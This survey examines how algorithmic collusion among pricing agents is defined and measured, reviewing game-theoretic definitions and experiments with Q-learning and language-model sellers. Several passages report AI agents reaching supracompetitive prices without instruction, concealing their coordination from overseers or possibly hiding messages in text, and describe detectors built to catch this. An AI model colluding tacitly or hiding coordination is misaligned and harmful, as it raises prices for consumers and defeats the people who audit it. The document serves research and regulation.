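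- **Rewards.** Suppose each seller pays a fine x in every week when both charge High. The trigger policy then needs δ ≥ (4 + x)/9. At δ = 0.9, a fine above 4.1 makes it fail, and no harsher threat is available to replace it.

A fine that prevents strong collusion may still leave weak collusion possible. With a fine of 4.5, sellers who charge High out of habit still earn 5.5 a week, more than the competitive 5. Only a fine of at least 5 removes that gain. Changing what sellers observe can also backfire, because sellers sometimes collude more easily when they know less, as in the earlier example with booms.

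*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation by Chica and co-authors in which Q-learning platforms received a reward penalty when their prices exceeded market averages. The measured level of collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Such a penalty depends only on prices, so it can be applied without establishing why they are high.

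### Punishment and harm to third parties

Joseph Harrington, an economist who writes on competition law, defines collusion by the sellers' conduct. Under his definition, sellers collude if their policies reward rivals for keeping to a supracompetitive price and punish them for departing from it. Sellers who charge high prices only because they never learned to undercut each other are not colluding.

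Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, define collusion by both conduct and harm. They start from Dilip Abreu's simple penal codes, which specify one normal path of play and a punishment path for each player. If a player deviates, even from a punishment, everyone switches to that player's punishment path. The whole plan must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The permanent trigger policy is a simple penal code in which the normal path is High for ever and both punishment paths are Low for ever.

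A code is trivial if all its paths are the same, because deviations then have no consequences. Sivachandran and Paleja call a joint policy collusive if it implements a non-trivial code and leaves a third party worse off than in the one-period equilibrium. The second condition excludes benign cooperation, such as two shops keeping a shared car park clean because each would stop if the other did.

Their definition is narrower than Harrington's. If sellers respond to a price cut with one week of Low and δ is 0.7, undercutting gains a seller 4 and costs it only 3.5, so the policies punish cuts but are not an equilibrium. A simple penal code also requires players to see who deviated. The definition therefore excludes a standard model of collusion, Green and Porter's, in which price wars start even though nobody has deviated.

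To detect punishment, Sivachandran and Paleja compare the probabilities with which a seller charges each price after its rival has kept to the expected price and after the rival has deviated. They measure the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 1 for the permanent trigger policy, because the seller always charges High in one case and Low in the other, and 0 for a seller who always charges the same price. They prove that in a two-player game with visible actions, a non-trivial penal code whose normal path is not a Nash equilibrium must produce a difference above some positive threshold.

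They then subtract a penalty proportional to this difference from each Q-learner's reward. If the penalty is large enough, any penal code that survives as a resting point is trivial. But sellers who never learned to undercut would incur no penalty, because they don't react to each other. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore also push the learners towards competitive prices. They support this step with simulations but no proof. The penalty could also apply to harmless reactions, such as when a seller takes a rival's low price as a sign that costs have fallen for both.

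### Regret in a seller's own data

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. Jason Hartline and co-authors propose auditing sellers' data for it. External regret compares the seller's record with always charging one price. After T weeks it is the largest value, over all prices a, of

(1/T) Σ [Rᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ(t)) − Rᵢ(aᵢ(t), a₋ᵢ(t))],

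where aᵢ(t) and a₋ᵢ(t) are the seller's and its rivals' prices in week t. Internal regret instead asks what the seller would have gained by replacing one of its prices with another wherever that price occurred.

The choice between external and internal regret matters in the earlier three-price example, where both sellers charged 10 in 60 per cent of weeks and 4 in the rest. Each earned more than it would have by charging any single price throughout, so neither has positive external regret and both would pass an audit for it. But either seller would have gained 2 in each of the weeks it charged 10, or 1.2 a week on average, by charging 6 instead, so both would fail an audit for internal regret.

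Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that agents that minimise external regret can collude in a standard market model. They also identify a broad class of learning agents that cannot, including all agents that minimise internal regret. In any game, agents in this class almost never end up playing actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. In the two-price example, where Low is dominant, they would almost never end up charging High.

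An auditor cannot tell from regret whether sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation or because they never learned to undercut. In either case, if both sellers charge High every week, each appears to have given up 4 a week by not charging Low. Under trigger policies, the gain would have lasted only one week, because the rival would then have switched to Low. The audit therefore tests whether sellers behave as in one-period competition, and a seller who is bad at setting prices may fail it. If a seller never tried Low, the auditor also needs a demand model or new price experiments to estimate what that price would have earned.

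### Agreement and intent

Idowu and colleagues report a common definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms, undertaken to gain an advantage at others' expense. This definition includes intent, which a POSG does not represent. A given pair of seller policies produces the same play whether the sellers agreed on them in secret or learned them separately. Evidence of intent must therefore come from outside the game, for example from messages, contracts or the software itself.

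Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate or reached a profitable state by chance, partly because models can hide messages in ordinary text. Written evidence can conceal collusion, but it can also suggest collusion that doesn't happen. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of AI agents, measures a coalition's gains separately from what its members write. It revealed "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often act otherwise.

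The formal model in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) labels each action in advance as collusive or socially beneficial and leaves out rewards. This avoids having to estimate everyone's returns, but somebody must already know which actions are collusive. In one environment where nobody had told the agents to collude, they mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Rose and colleagues therefore look for signs of collusion in the models' internal activations. Detectors trained on agents instructed to collude worked almost perfectly on a blackjack task with hidden signals, but only partly when collusion arose without instructions.

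Courts also need evidence of more than high prices, since tacit collusion alone does not violate US antitrust law. A definition based on returns may be of little use in court even if it suits an experiment. Chassang and Ortner (2022) argue in *Regulating Collusion* that economic analysis of collusion should model courts as they are, not as economists think they should be.

### Four test cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on four cases, all with perfect monitoring and δ = 0.9.

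1. Both sellers follow the permanent trigger policy.
2. Both always charge High because they never learned to undercut.
3. One pricing provider charges High for both.
4. High is also the competitive price. To make it so, suppose that a seller who undercuts its rival earns 9 instead of 14, and the rival earns 6 instead of 2. High then earns more whatever the other seller charges.

| Definition | Baseline | Trigger policy | Never learned to undercut | One provider | High is competitive |
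|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak collusion | Always Low | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sellers count as separate agents | Yes |
| Weak collusion | One-period equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sellers count as separate agents | No |
| Strong collusion | Always Low | Yes | No | Depends on the sellers' options | No |
| Reward and punishment (Harrington) | Competitive price | Yes | No | Only if the software retaliates | No |
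| Penal code and third-party harm (Sivachandran and Paleja) | One-period equilibrium | Yes | No | Only if the software retaliates | No |
| Regret (Hartline and co-authors) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement with intent | None | Only with outside evidence | No | Depends on what the parties agreed | No |

A study that reports only prices and profits can establish weak collusion, but distinguishing sellers that use trigger policies from sellers that never learned to undercut requires a deviation test.

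For the shared provider, whether the collusion is weak or strong depends on how the modeller specifies the game. If a seller can override the software and the software keeps charging High for the other seller, overriding is profitable and the collusion is only weak. If the software responds to an override by charging Low for the other seller from then on, it is carrying out a trigger policy and the collusion is strong. The collusion is also strong if each seller decides only whether to hire the provider, and the provider charges Low for any client whose rival has not hired it. In that game, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to hire the provider and earn 10 a week each, and another for neither to hire it and each to earn 5. If the modeller instead treats both sellers as one agent earning their joint profit, neither version of the definition can apply, because collusion requires more than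 one agent.

Sivachandran and Paleja open their paper with a case of this kind. The US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in August 2024, claiming that landlords had used its pricing program to raise rents together. Threats may be unnecessary when the same software sets prices for several competitors, and the arrangement would then fall outside the paper's own definition of collusion.

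The competitive High price counts as weak collusion only because the baseline is a pair of Low prices that neither seller would choose. Requiring the baseline to be an equilibrium prevents this here, but not in every market. Suppose a seller who undercuts earns 9, as before, but its rival earns only 2. High is then the best reply to High, and Low is the best reply to Low, so the one-period game has two equilibria. Always charging High is strongly collusive relative to always charging Low, even though neither seller threatens the other or has any regret.

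## Experiments with learning and language-model sellers

A deviation test can help distinguish sellers that would retaliate against a price cut from sellers that never learned to undercut, but only some experiments with pricing software include one. The price cuts used also differ between tests, which can change the conclusion.

### Q-learning sellers who see each other's prices

The standard experiment comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and co-authors. Two Q-learning programs sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. Each chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' prices from the period before, so its table has 225 rows and monitoring is perfect. A seller that charges pᵢ sells

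qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)],

where the sum runs over all sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy from nobody. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. Many later studies, including several with language models, use the same market, so their prices are easy to compare.

The programs settled on prices well above 1.47. Calvano and co-authors then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut too, and both prices soon returned to their old level. In their 2020 paper, they interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, and the result became the main evidence that simple software can learn tacit collusion.

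Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and a discount factor of 0.95. The average price was about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then stopped all learning and forced one seller in each pair to cut its price for one period. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 946 (92 per cent of all pairs). Up to this point, the findings match the 2020 result.

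Next they calculated the most profitable policy against each rival. A rival with a fixed table reacts only to last period's two prices, so finding this policy is a decision problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. On average, a seller could have earned 17.5 per cent more by switching to that policy. Both sellers were playing best replies to each other in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

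The two tests can disagree because the seller in the first test returns to its old policy immediately after the forced cut. In the two-price example with δ = 0.7, suppose the rival answers a cut with one week of Low and then returns to High, whatever the seller does in the meantime. A seller that cuts for one week and then returns to High gains 4 in the first week but earns 2 instead of 10 in the second, for an overall loss of 0.7 × 8 − 4 = 1.6. If it stays at Low during the rival's week of punishment, it earns 5 in that week and gains 4 − 0.7 × 5 = 0.5 overall. The punishment therefore appears to deter cuts in the first test, even though a two-week cut is profitable.

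Game theorists often check an equilibrium by testing only one-period deviations, but this is valid only if they test them after every possible history. Here the seller makes its mistake after the price cut, when it returns to High too early, so a test that starts from the usual prices does not detect it.

In 2020, Calvano and co-authors reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the usual path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the result of a check on one-step changes, which would explain most of the gap between one half and one in 1,024. Training may also explain some of the gap, because they trained their sellers for a fixed two million periods, whereas Calvano and co-authors trained theirs until their policies had been stable for 100,000 periods. In five pairs trained to that stability standard, the best deviation still gained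 10.4 per cent on average, but five pairs are too few to show how often longer training leads to a true equilibrium.

Other tests on the same frozen sellers also make the retaliation look less like a threat aimed at price-cutters:

- When the researchers forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded with a cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, every possible combination of last period's prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Any disturbance would therefore be followed by a return.
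- Against a scripted rival that followed the permanent trigger policy and started at the high price, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut within four periods and so lost the high price for good.

The reaction to price rises, which Epivent and Lambin had already found, is weak evidence by itself, since an equilibrium policy may punish any departure from the expected price. The best-reply calculation is stronger evidence. The table was also large enough to hold a real punishment, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a permanent trigger policy into one of the same size and it worked as intended.

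The high prices also depended on the two sellers having learned together. When sellers from different training runs met with learning switched off, the price index (0 at the competitive price, 1 at the monopoly price) fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and co-authors had also paired sellers from different runs, but with learning switched on. The sellers' extra profit fell from 85 per cent of the monopoly gain to about 20 per cent and then partly recovered, over tens of thousands of periods.

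Soft actor-critic programs, which can charge any price in a range, may do better. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) finds that these programs, which observe market prices and their own profits, can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments make one-period deviations unprofitable, and Frick concludes that the high prices are mutual best responses. However, testing only one-period deviations could miss longer profitable ones, as in the example above. Where punishments do not support the high price, the profitable deviations are typically worth only hundredths of a per cent, so the sellers' strategies are close to best replies against the deviations tested.

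### Noisy demand and unequal information

In all these markets, a seller can see exactly what its rival charged. The 2021 experiment by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues is closer to a POSG. Two Q-learning firms choose quantities while demand varies at random, and each sees the market price but not the other's output, as in Green and Porter's model.

Once the firms had learned to restrict output, low prices set off price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. The price wars occurred whether a deviation or weak demand had caused the low price, as the theory of public signals requires. The experiment shows that trial and error can produce such price wars without an agreement, which Green and Porter had thought unlikely. Its uncertainty comes from temporary shocks, so it lacks the changing hidden state of a general POSG.

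*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) varies who knows the state of demand. When Q-learning sellers observe the shocks, they still collude. After a deviation the price drops quickly, often to the competitive level, and stays there until the sellers happen on certain prices that lead them back up. If only one seller is informed, however, it charges less when demand is strong, much as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, and its uninformed rival responds as it would to a deviation. Price wars then spread from strong to weak demand until prices are low in both.

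Sellers can therefore lose the high price although neither has tried to cheat. The result also shows why the number of "informed" sellers is a poor guide to the risk of collusion. That risk depends on whether a seller can tell a price cut from an ordinary response to news it has not received.

### Language models take over the pricing

Language models start with whatever their training text contains about pricing, competition and price wars, and they settle far sooner than Q-learners, which start from nothing and need a very large number of periods. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, were the first to put language models into Calvano and co-authors' market. The sellers ran on GPT-4 for 300 periods, with an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Their memory consisted of recent market data and the short plans and insights they had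 written for themselves.

The models quickly reached supracompetitive prices and profits without any instruction to coordinate. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt affected how high they went. Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they examined whether the models responded to competitors' past prices in ways consistent with reward and punishment.

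The fear may be unfounded. If so, two sellers who both hold back could be in a self-confirming equilibrium. A model's written plans are evidence of what it expects its rival to do, but only testing the rival can show whether that expectation is right.

### Differences between sellers, and a problem with the benchmark

Firms that buy pricing software will rarely have identical models, data and goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests how much these differences matter in the same market, mostly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Each seller sees its latest plan and up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices, but not the demand formula. The prompt gives it a discount factor of 0.95 ("patient") or 0 ("myopic"). Each condition was run ten times, and a run ended once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for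 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

Two patient sellers settled at 1.80 on average, 22 per cent above the benchmark, while two myopic sellers settled at the benchmark. A patient seller paired with a myopic one averaged 1.62, 10 per cent above the benchmark. Pairing the model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters made little difference to the price (21 per cent above) but more than doubled the time it took to settle. Against a Q-learner trained beforehand, the model never reached a stable high price. Prices ended 2 per cent above the benchmark if the Q-learner's table was frozen and 8 per cent above if the table kept updating.

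When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the elevation fell to 7 per cent. Demand in this market has no noise, so that seller could have worked out the rival's price from its own sales if it had known the demand formula. At a price of 1.60, for example, it sells 0.41 units if the rival charges 1.55 and 0.61 if the rival charges 1.80. In a representative run, it held its price near 1.60 while the better-informed seller tried lower prices, met no response and settled at 1.55. This fits the general idea that sellers who cannot detect price cuts encourage rivals to make them, but the setting does not match the specific models of private monitoring, in which signals are noisy.

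The study's results for larger markets need correcting. It reports prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, and concludes that more competitors break up collusion. But it measures all three against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the same demand formula gives the correct figures.

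| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Elevation above it | Elevation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 3% |

Three sellers charged exactly the joint monopoly price, which is 2.00 in a market of three. Four sellers priced about as far above their own benchmark as two sellers did. Five sellers never met the criterion for a stable price. Their figure, the average of the lowest price in the last round, was still 15 per cent above the competitive price. Adding sellers beyond the third lowered prices, as the classical theory predicts, but not to the competitive level.

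Prices can also mislead when they exceed the monopoly level. In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, 57 per cent above the benchmark and well above the monopoly price of 1.93. At that price they lose so many customers that, by the demand formula, they would earn only about 14 per cent of the extra profit available from moving from competition to monopoly. Customers are worse off than under a perfect cartel, but it's hard to call this successful collusion.

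When told to avoid collusion, two patient sellers using the same model charged about 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price of 1.47, so they were not competing in the economic sense either. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) paired models from three providers in a market where firms choose quantities of two goods. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

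*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports no experiments with forced price cuts, and states that it measures outcomes, not the mechanism behind them. Its stopping rule ends a run once prices have agreed for 100 rounds, so it would miss a later breakdown.

### Prompts that improve with experience

A firm that uses a language model can also let software rewrite the model's instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* studies this in a two-seller market where price sensitivity changes slowly. Each seller sees its own costs, sales and profits and the prices of both products, and keeps notes on its reasoning. After each round of simulated markets, another language model reads the complete records and revises the general advice that both sellers then receive.

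Total profit did not change significantly over three rounds of revision. But prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing, with a significant difference between the first and last advice (p = 0.03). The advice, which also worked in markets not used to optimise it, was to keep stable discounts relative to other sellers and avoid exact ties.

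Both sellers got the same advice from an optimiser that used both sellers' records. Independent firms would not normally share such a source of advice, so the set-up is closer to a market in which one provider advises both competitors. The advice acts as the correlation device in a correlated equilibrium. The optimiser's instructions forbade using the advice as a secret channel, but sellers who follow the same public rules may not need one. The main experiments compare prices and profits but do not show what a seller would gain by ignoring the advice.

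### Four model families in one market

Lee puts four sellers in Calvano and co-authors' market and varies which company's model runs each one: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash model, all with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Each seller receives the last 20 periods of all four prices and of its own sales and profits, plus a plan and an insight from the previous period, each up to 40 words long. Lee runs each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run, and uses the correct benchmarks for four sellers, 1.33 and 2.05.

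Lee's main index measures profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude reached 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. GPT's index was negative because its sellers set prices too high. Their average price was 2.62, and in 14 of 20 runs it drifted so far above the monopoly price that profits collapsed. Prices were also too high in four of the Gemini runs, where they stayed at the opening price of 3.00. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the models' output described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

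The effect of mixing models varied. Gemini and Claude together reached an index of 0.92, higher than either alone, and Gemini raised a market with DeepSeek to 0.73. A market with one seller of each kind reached only 0.02. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones, a difference that is not significant. After correction for the number of comparisons, most of the effects of individual mixtures are also too uncertain to rely on. The evidence on stability is stronger, since only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers stabilised, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

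Lee recorded how sellers responded when a rival undercut them by at least a cent, without forcing any price cuts. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded with a cut of their own about half the time. Later, Gemini sellers did so in 22 per cent of cases and Claude sellers in 18 per cent. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. This small gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini.

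This is closer to price leadership than to a trigger policy. One seller keeps the price up, others charge slightly less and earn more, and the leader mostly lets them. In repeated-game theory, such weak retaliation invites larger cuts. A seller who cut to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The models seldom made such a cut, so nobody knows whether one would have met a stronger response. Larger models with more reasoning might discover that these cuts are profitable, or might punish them.

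### Electricity generators with private histories

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) matches the information structure of a POSG more closely than any of the language-model studies. Four generators sell power into a small grid with seven locations. After each round, a generator sees its own output and profit and the public price at every location, but not the others' bids. It bases its next bid on a private history of its own bids and observations. But demand, costs and the grid stay fixed within each scenario, so the game again has no changing hidden state.

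The generators learn by an actor-critic method. During training, the critic, which estimates values, may use information about the whole market that competing firms would not share. After training, each generator acts only on its own history.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained generators in 18 scenarios and ran further tests on the three that looked most suspicious. In the first test, they forced one generator to make the most profitable one-period bid against the others' latest bids. In two scenarios, the rivals lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later moved back towards their earlier bids. In the third scenario, the rivals showed no clear response.

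The second test retrained the generators with a very short memory and almost no concern for future profit. Retaliation disappeared in the two scenarios that had shown it, as the theory predicts, but bids did not systematically fall. Limited transmission lines leave some buyers with few alternative suppliers, so a generator that serves them can bid high even if it cares only about current profit. Much of the high price therefore did not depend on the retaliation that the generators had learned. The study's price benchmark also assumes that every generator bids its marginal cost, so some of the measured markup may be market power that generators have even in the one-period game.

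In the third test, the generators took turns choosing the most profitable bid against the others' current bids. In the same two scenarios, the first moves raised profits and the later ones brought them below their starting level. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as a sign of collusion, but it is a weak one, because two sellers in the two-price example who charge High out of habit would also pass. The first to switch to Low would raise its profit from 10 to 14, and once the other followed, both would earn 5. The test shows that high prices are worth protecting, but not that the learned policies protect them or are best replies to each other.

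Subject to these limits, the two scenarios are good evidence that programs with private histories can learn to retaliate based on public prices. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because they were deliberately chosen from cases that looked suspicious.

### Traders who share a bias

Retaliation is easier to separate from faulty learning in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate Q-learning traders that have better information than the rest of the market about an asset's value. Other traders buy and sell at random. The informed traders observe past prices but not each other's orders. Large orders move the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit from knowing it. The informed traders would therefore earn more in total if they all traded cautiously, but each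 has an incentive to trade more than its share.

The traders learn to earn more than in the competitive equilibrium. When there is little random trading and prices are not too efficient, the price reveals a good deal about the informed traders' orders, and they learn trigger policies in which an unusually aggressive order leads the others to trade aggressively too. When random trading is heavy, the price reveals too little for anyone to detect a deviation, so in theory trigger policies cannot work, but profits still stay above the competitive level.

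The second result comes from a bias in learning. Suppose, in the two-price example, that choosing Low against a rival at High still earns 14 on average but pays either 4 or 24 with equal probability, while High always pays 10. A program tries each price once, then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. If its first try at Low pays 4, it never tries Low again. If the first try pays 24, it keeps choosing Low, and its estimate falls towards 14. The program therefore corrects an overestimate of Low but not an underestimate, and more than half of such programs will end up at High.

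In the trading market, aggressive orders have more variable profits, so this bias works against them. Traders that learn in the same way share this bias, and all become too cautious. This can happen even if they don't observe each other, remember anything about each other or respond to any threat.

Noise weakens trigger policies because it hides deviations, but it strengthens the bias because it produces more unlucky results. An authority that made prices noisier to stop retaliation could therefore leave profits unchanged. Making programs test rejected actions more often would target the bias directly.

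Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite pricing experiments by Hansen and co-authors in which simple learning programs reach supracompetitive prices even though they have no way to punish anyone.

### Experiments in which collusion failed

Several negative results fit the idea that faulty learning often keeps prices high. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that when sellers care only about current profit, prices become competitive if the program also updates its values for prices it did not charge, using what those prices would have earned. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learners that test other prices often enough do not collude.

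Market rules also affect whether learning algorithms collude. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz with Q-learning bidders. The bidders reached the competitive equilibrium in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but bid collusively in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. They stopped bidding collusively when they could see the previous highest bid and use it to calculate what other bids would have earned. Stigler's argument about monitoring would suggest that more information about rivals leads to more collusion, but here it led to less because the bidders used it to correct their own mistakes.

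Igor Sadoune, Marcelin Joanis and Andrea Lodi (2024) modelled public procurement as a Minimum Price Markov Game, in which the lowest bid wins. Learning bidders generally failed to coordinate on high bids unless their design favoured it. When they did coordinate, they did so because early high bids had reinforced themselves.

These failures limit how far the positive results apply to software in general. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that sellers commonly use it to set prices.

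### Which experiments show more than high prices

The table sorts the main positive results by the strongest claim that their tests support. "Mutual best reply" stands for the full Nash condition.

| Experiment | What a seller learns about rivals | Test | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and co-authors (2020) | Exact prices | Forced one-period cut; check along the usual path | Retaliation; by their own measure, Nash equilibrium on the path in about half of sessions |
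| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Exact prices | Forced cut and rise; exact best reply | Retaliation in nearly all pairs; mutual best reply in 1 of 1,024 |
| Frick | Exact prices | One-period deviations | No profitable one-period deviation in 36% of simulations |
| Calzolari and colleagues (2021) | Noisy public price | Reaction to deviations and to weak demand | Retaliation |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | Public prices only | Forced deviation; retraining with short memory | Retaliation in two of three selected scenarios |
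| Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) | Noisy public price | Comparison of markets with little and much noise | Retaliation with little noise, learning bias with much |
| Fish and colleagues | Exact prices | Responses to past prices; analysis of written plans | High prices, with signs of retaliation |
| Lee | Exact prices | Reactions to undercutting that happened to occur | High prices, with little retaliation once they settle |
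| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Exact prices, except in the low-data condition | None | High prices |
| *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* | Exact prices | None in the main experiments | High prices |

None of the language-model experiments shows that the sellers' strategies are best replies to each other. This is also harder to check than with Q-learners, because a language model's next price depends on a long text rather than on one of 225 rows in a table. A researcher could still hold one model's instructions fixed and train a challenger to earn as much as possible against it. If the challenger earned more than the seller it replaced, the high price would not be an equilibrium, but if it didn't, a better challenger still might.

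## How deployed agents map onto the game

In an experiment, the researcher designs the game and knows every element of it. An outsider studying software that sets prices in a real market has to reconstruct the game from product documents, court papers and price data, which contain little trace of some of the elements that matter most for collusion.

### Who the player is

The parts of a pricing agent built on a language model may belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and the scaffold adds tools such as a memory. An AI company trains the model, a vendor may supply the rest, and the seller writes the instructions and keeps the profit.

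In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the player should be whoever can make such a change. Usually that is the seller, who can rewrite the agent's instructions, override a price or cancel the subscription. A vendor's update changes the policies of all its customers at once, so it is not a deviation by any one seller. If the sellers cannot override the vendor's prices, the vendor is effectively the only player.

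Rivals that run the same model are still separate players by this test, but their policies may be almost identical. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Two copies of a pricing agent that receive the same data and do not randomise will always charge the same price. In the two-price example, they would earn 10 each or 5 each, never 14 and 2. An observer would see no undercutting and could not learn from the price record how either copy would respond to it.

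Reid and colleagues also sort deployments by who governs the agents. If one organisation governs them all, the agents can share a reward, which makes the game a Dec-POMDP. Competing sellers usually meet either on a platform with common rules or on the open internet, which has no central authority. A platform's operator could record every price and even run a deviation test, but it is unclear who could do either on the open internet.

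### What an outsider can fill in

The table specifies the game for three deployments. The third comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Language-model agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and take customers' requests over Slack. "Guess" marks entries that an outsider has to infer.

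| Element | Petrol-station software in Germany | Rental software with pooled data | Office vending machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Brand or station owner (guess) | Landlord, or the vendor if landlords rarely reject its advice (guess) | The company that runs the agents |
| Hidden state | Local demand | Demand for flats | What office workers want to buy |
| Observations | Rivals' posted prices, own sales | Own leases, and a recommended rent based on many landlords' data | Own sales, supplier offers, customer messages |
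| Actions | Pump prices | Rents | Prices, stock, choice of supplier |
| Reward | Profit (guess) | Rental profit (guess) | Profit, plus whatever training has added (guess) |
| Memory | Guess | At least the stored lease data; how the software uses it is a guess | Guess |
| Patience | Guess | Guess | Guess |

Public documents describe observations and actions reasonably well. Reward, memory and patience are mostly guesses, although retaliation depends on the last two.

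An agent's memory includes whatever it can look up. Suppose that at the end of each day a harness deletes everything a pricing agent has written, but the agent can consult a chart of the last 30 days' prices on a public website. The agent can still punish a rival for a price cut made three weeks ago. An auditor who inspected only the agent's own files would wrongly conclude that it couldn't respond to price cuts from earlier days.

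Patience is difficult to infer because the owner's discount factor may differ from the software's. Interest of 5 per cent a year gives the owner a weekly discount factor of about 0.999, but software that chooses the price that earns the most this week has a discount factor of 0. A seller may also replace its software. If it does so with probability 0.1 each week and the new program starts afresh, the old program's effective discount factor is only about 0.9.

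### Petrol stations in Germany

Some of the best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report their prices to a public authority, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could see the prices but not which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these abrupt changes occurred around 2017.

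Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a station whose margins were already rising might be more willing to pay for software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a national decision should not depend on conditions at a single station. The method would fail if headquarters simultaneously introduced something else that raised margins, such as a new loyalty scheme.

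In the 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimate that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The published version adds markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

The software did not raise margins at stations without local competitors. Better demand prediction should have raised margins there too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation for the increase elsewhere. The economists also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, and they interpreted this delay as a sign that the programs had learned to collude tacitly.

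The delay fits that explanation, but programs that gradually stopped testing low prices could produce the same pattern. Without a deviation test, the data can't show which happened. The economists say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands. With non-adoption as the baseline, the two-station result would count as weak collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, provided the stations' profits rose along with their margins.

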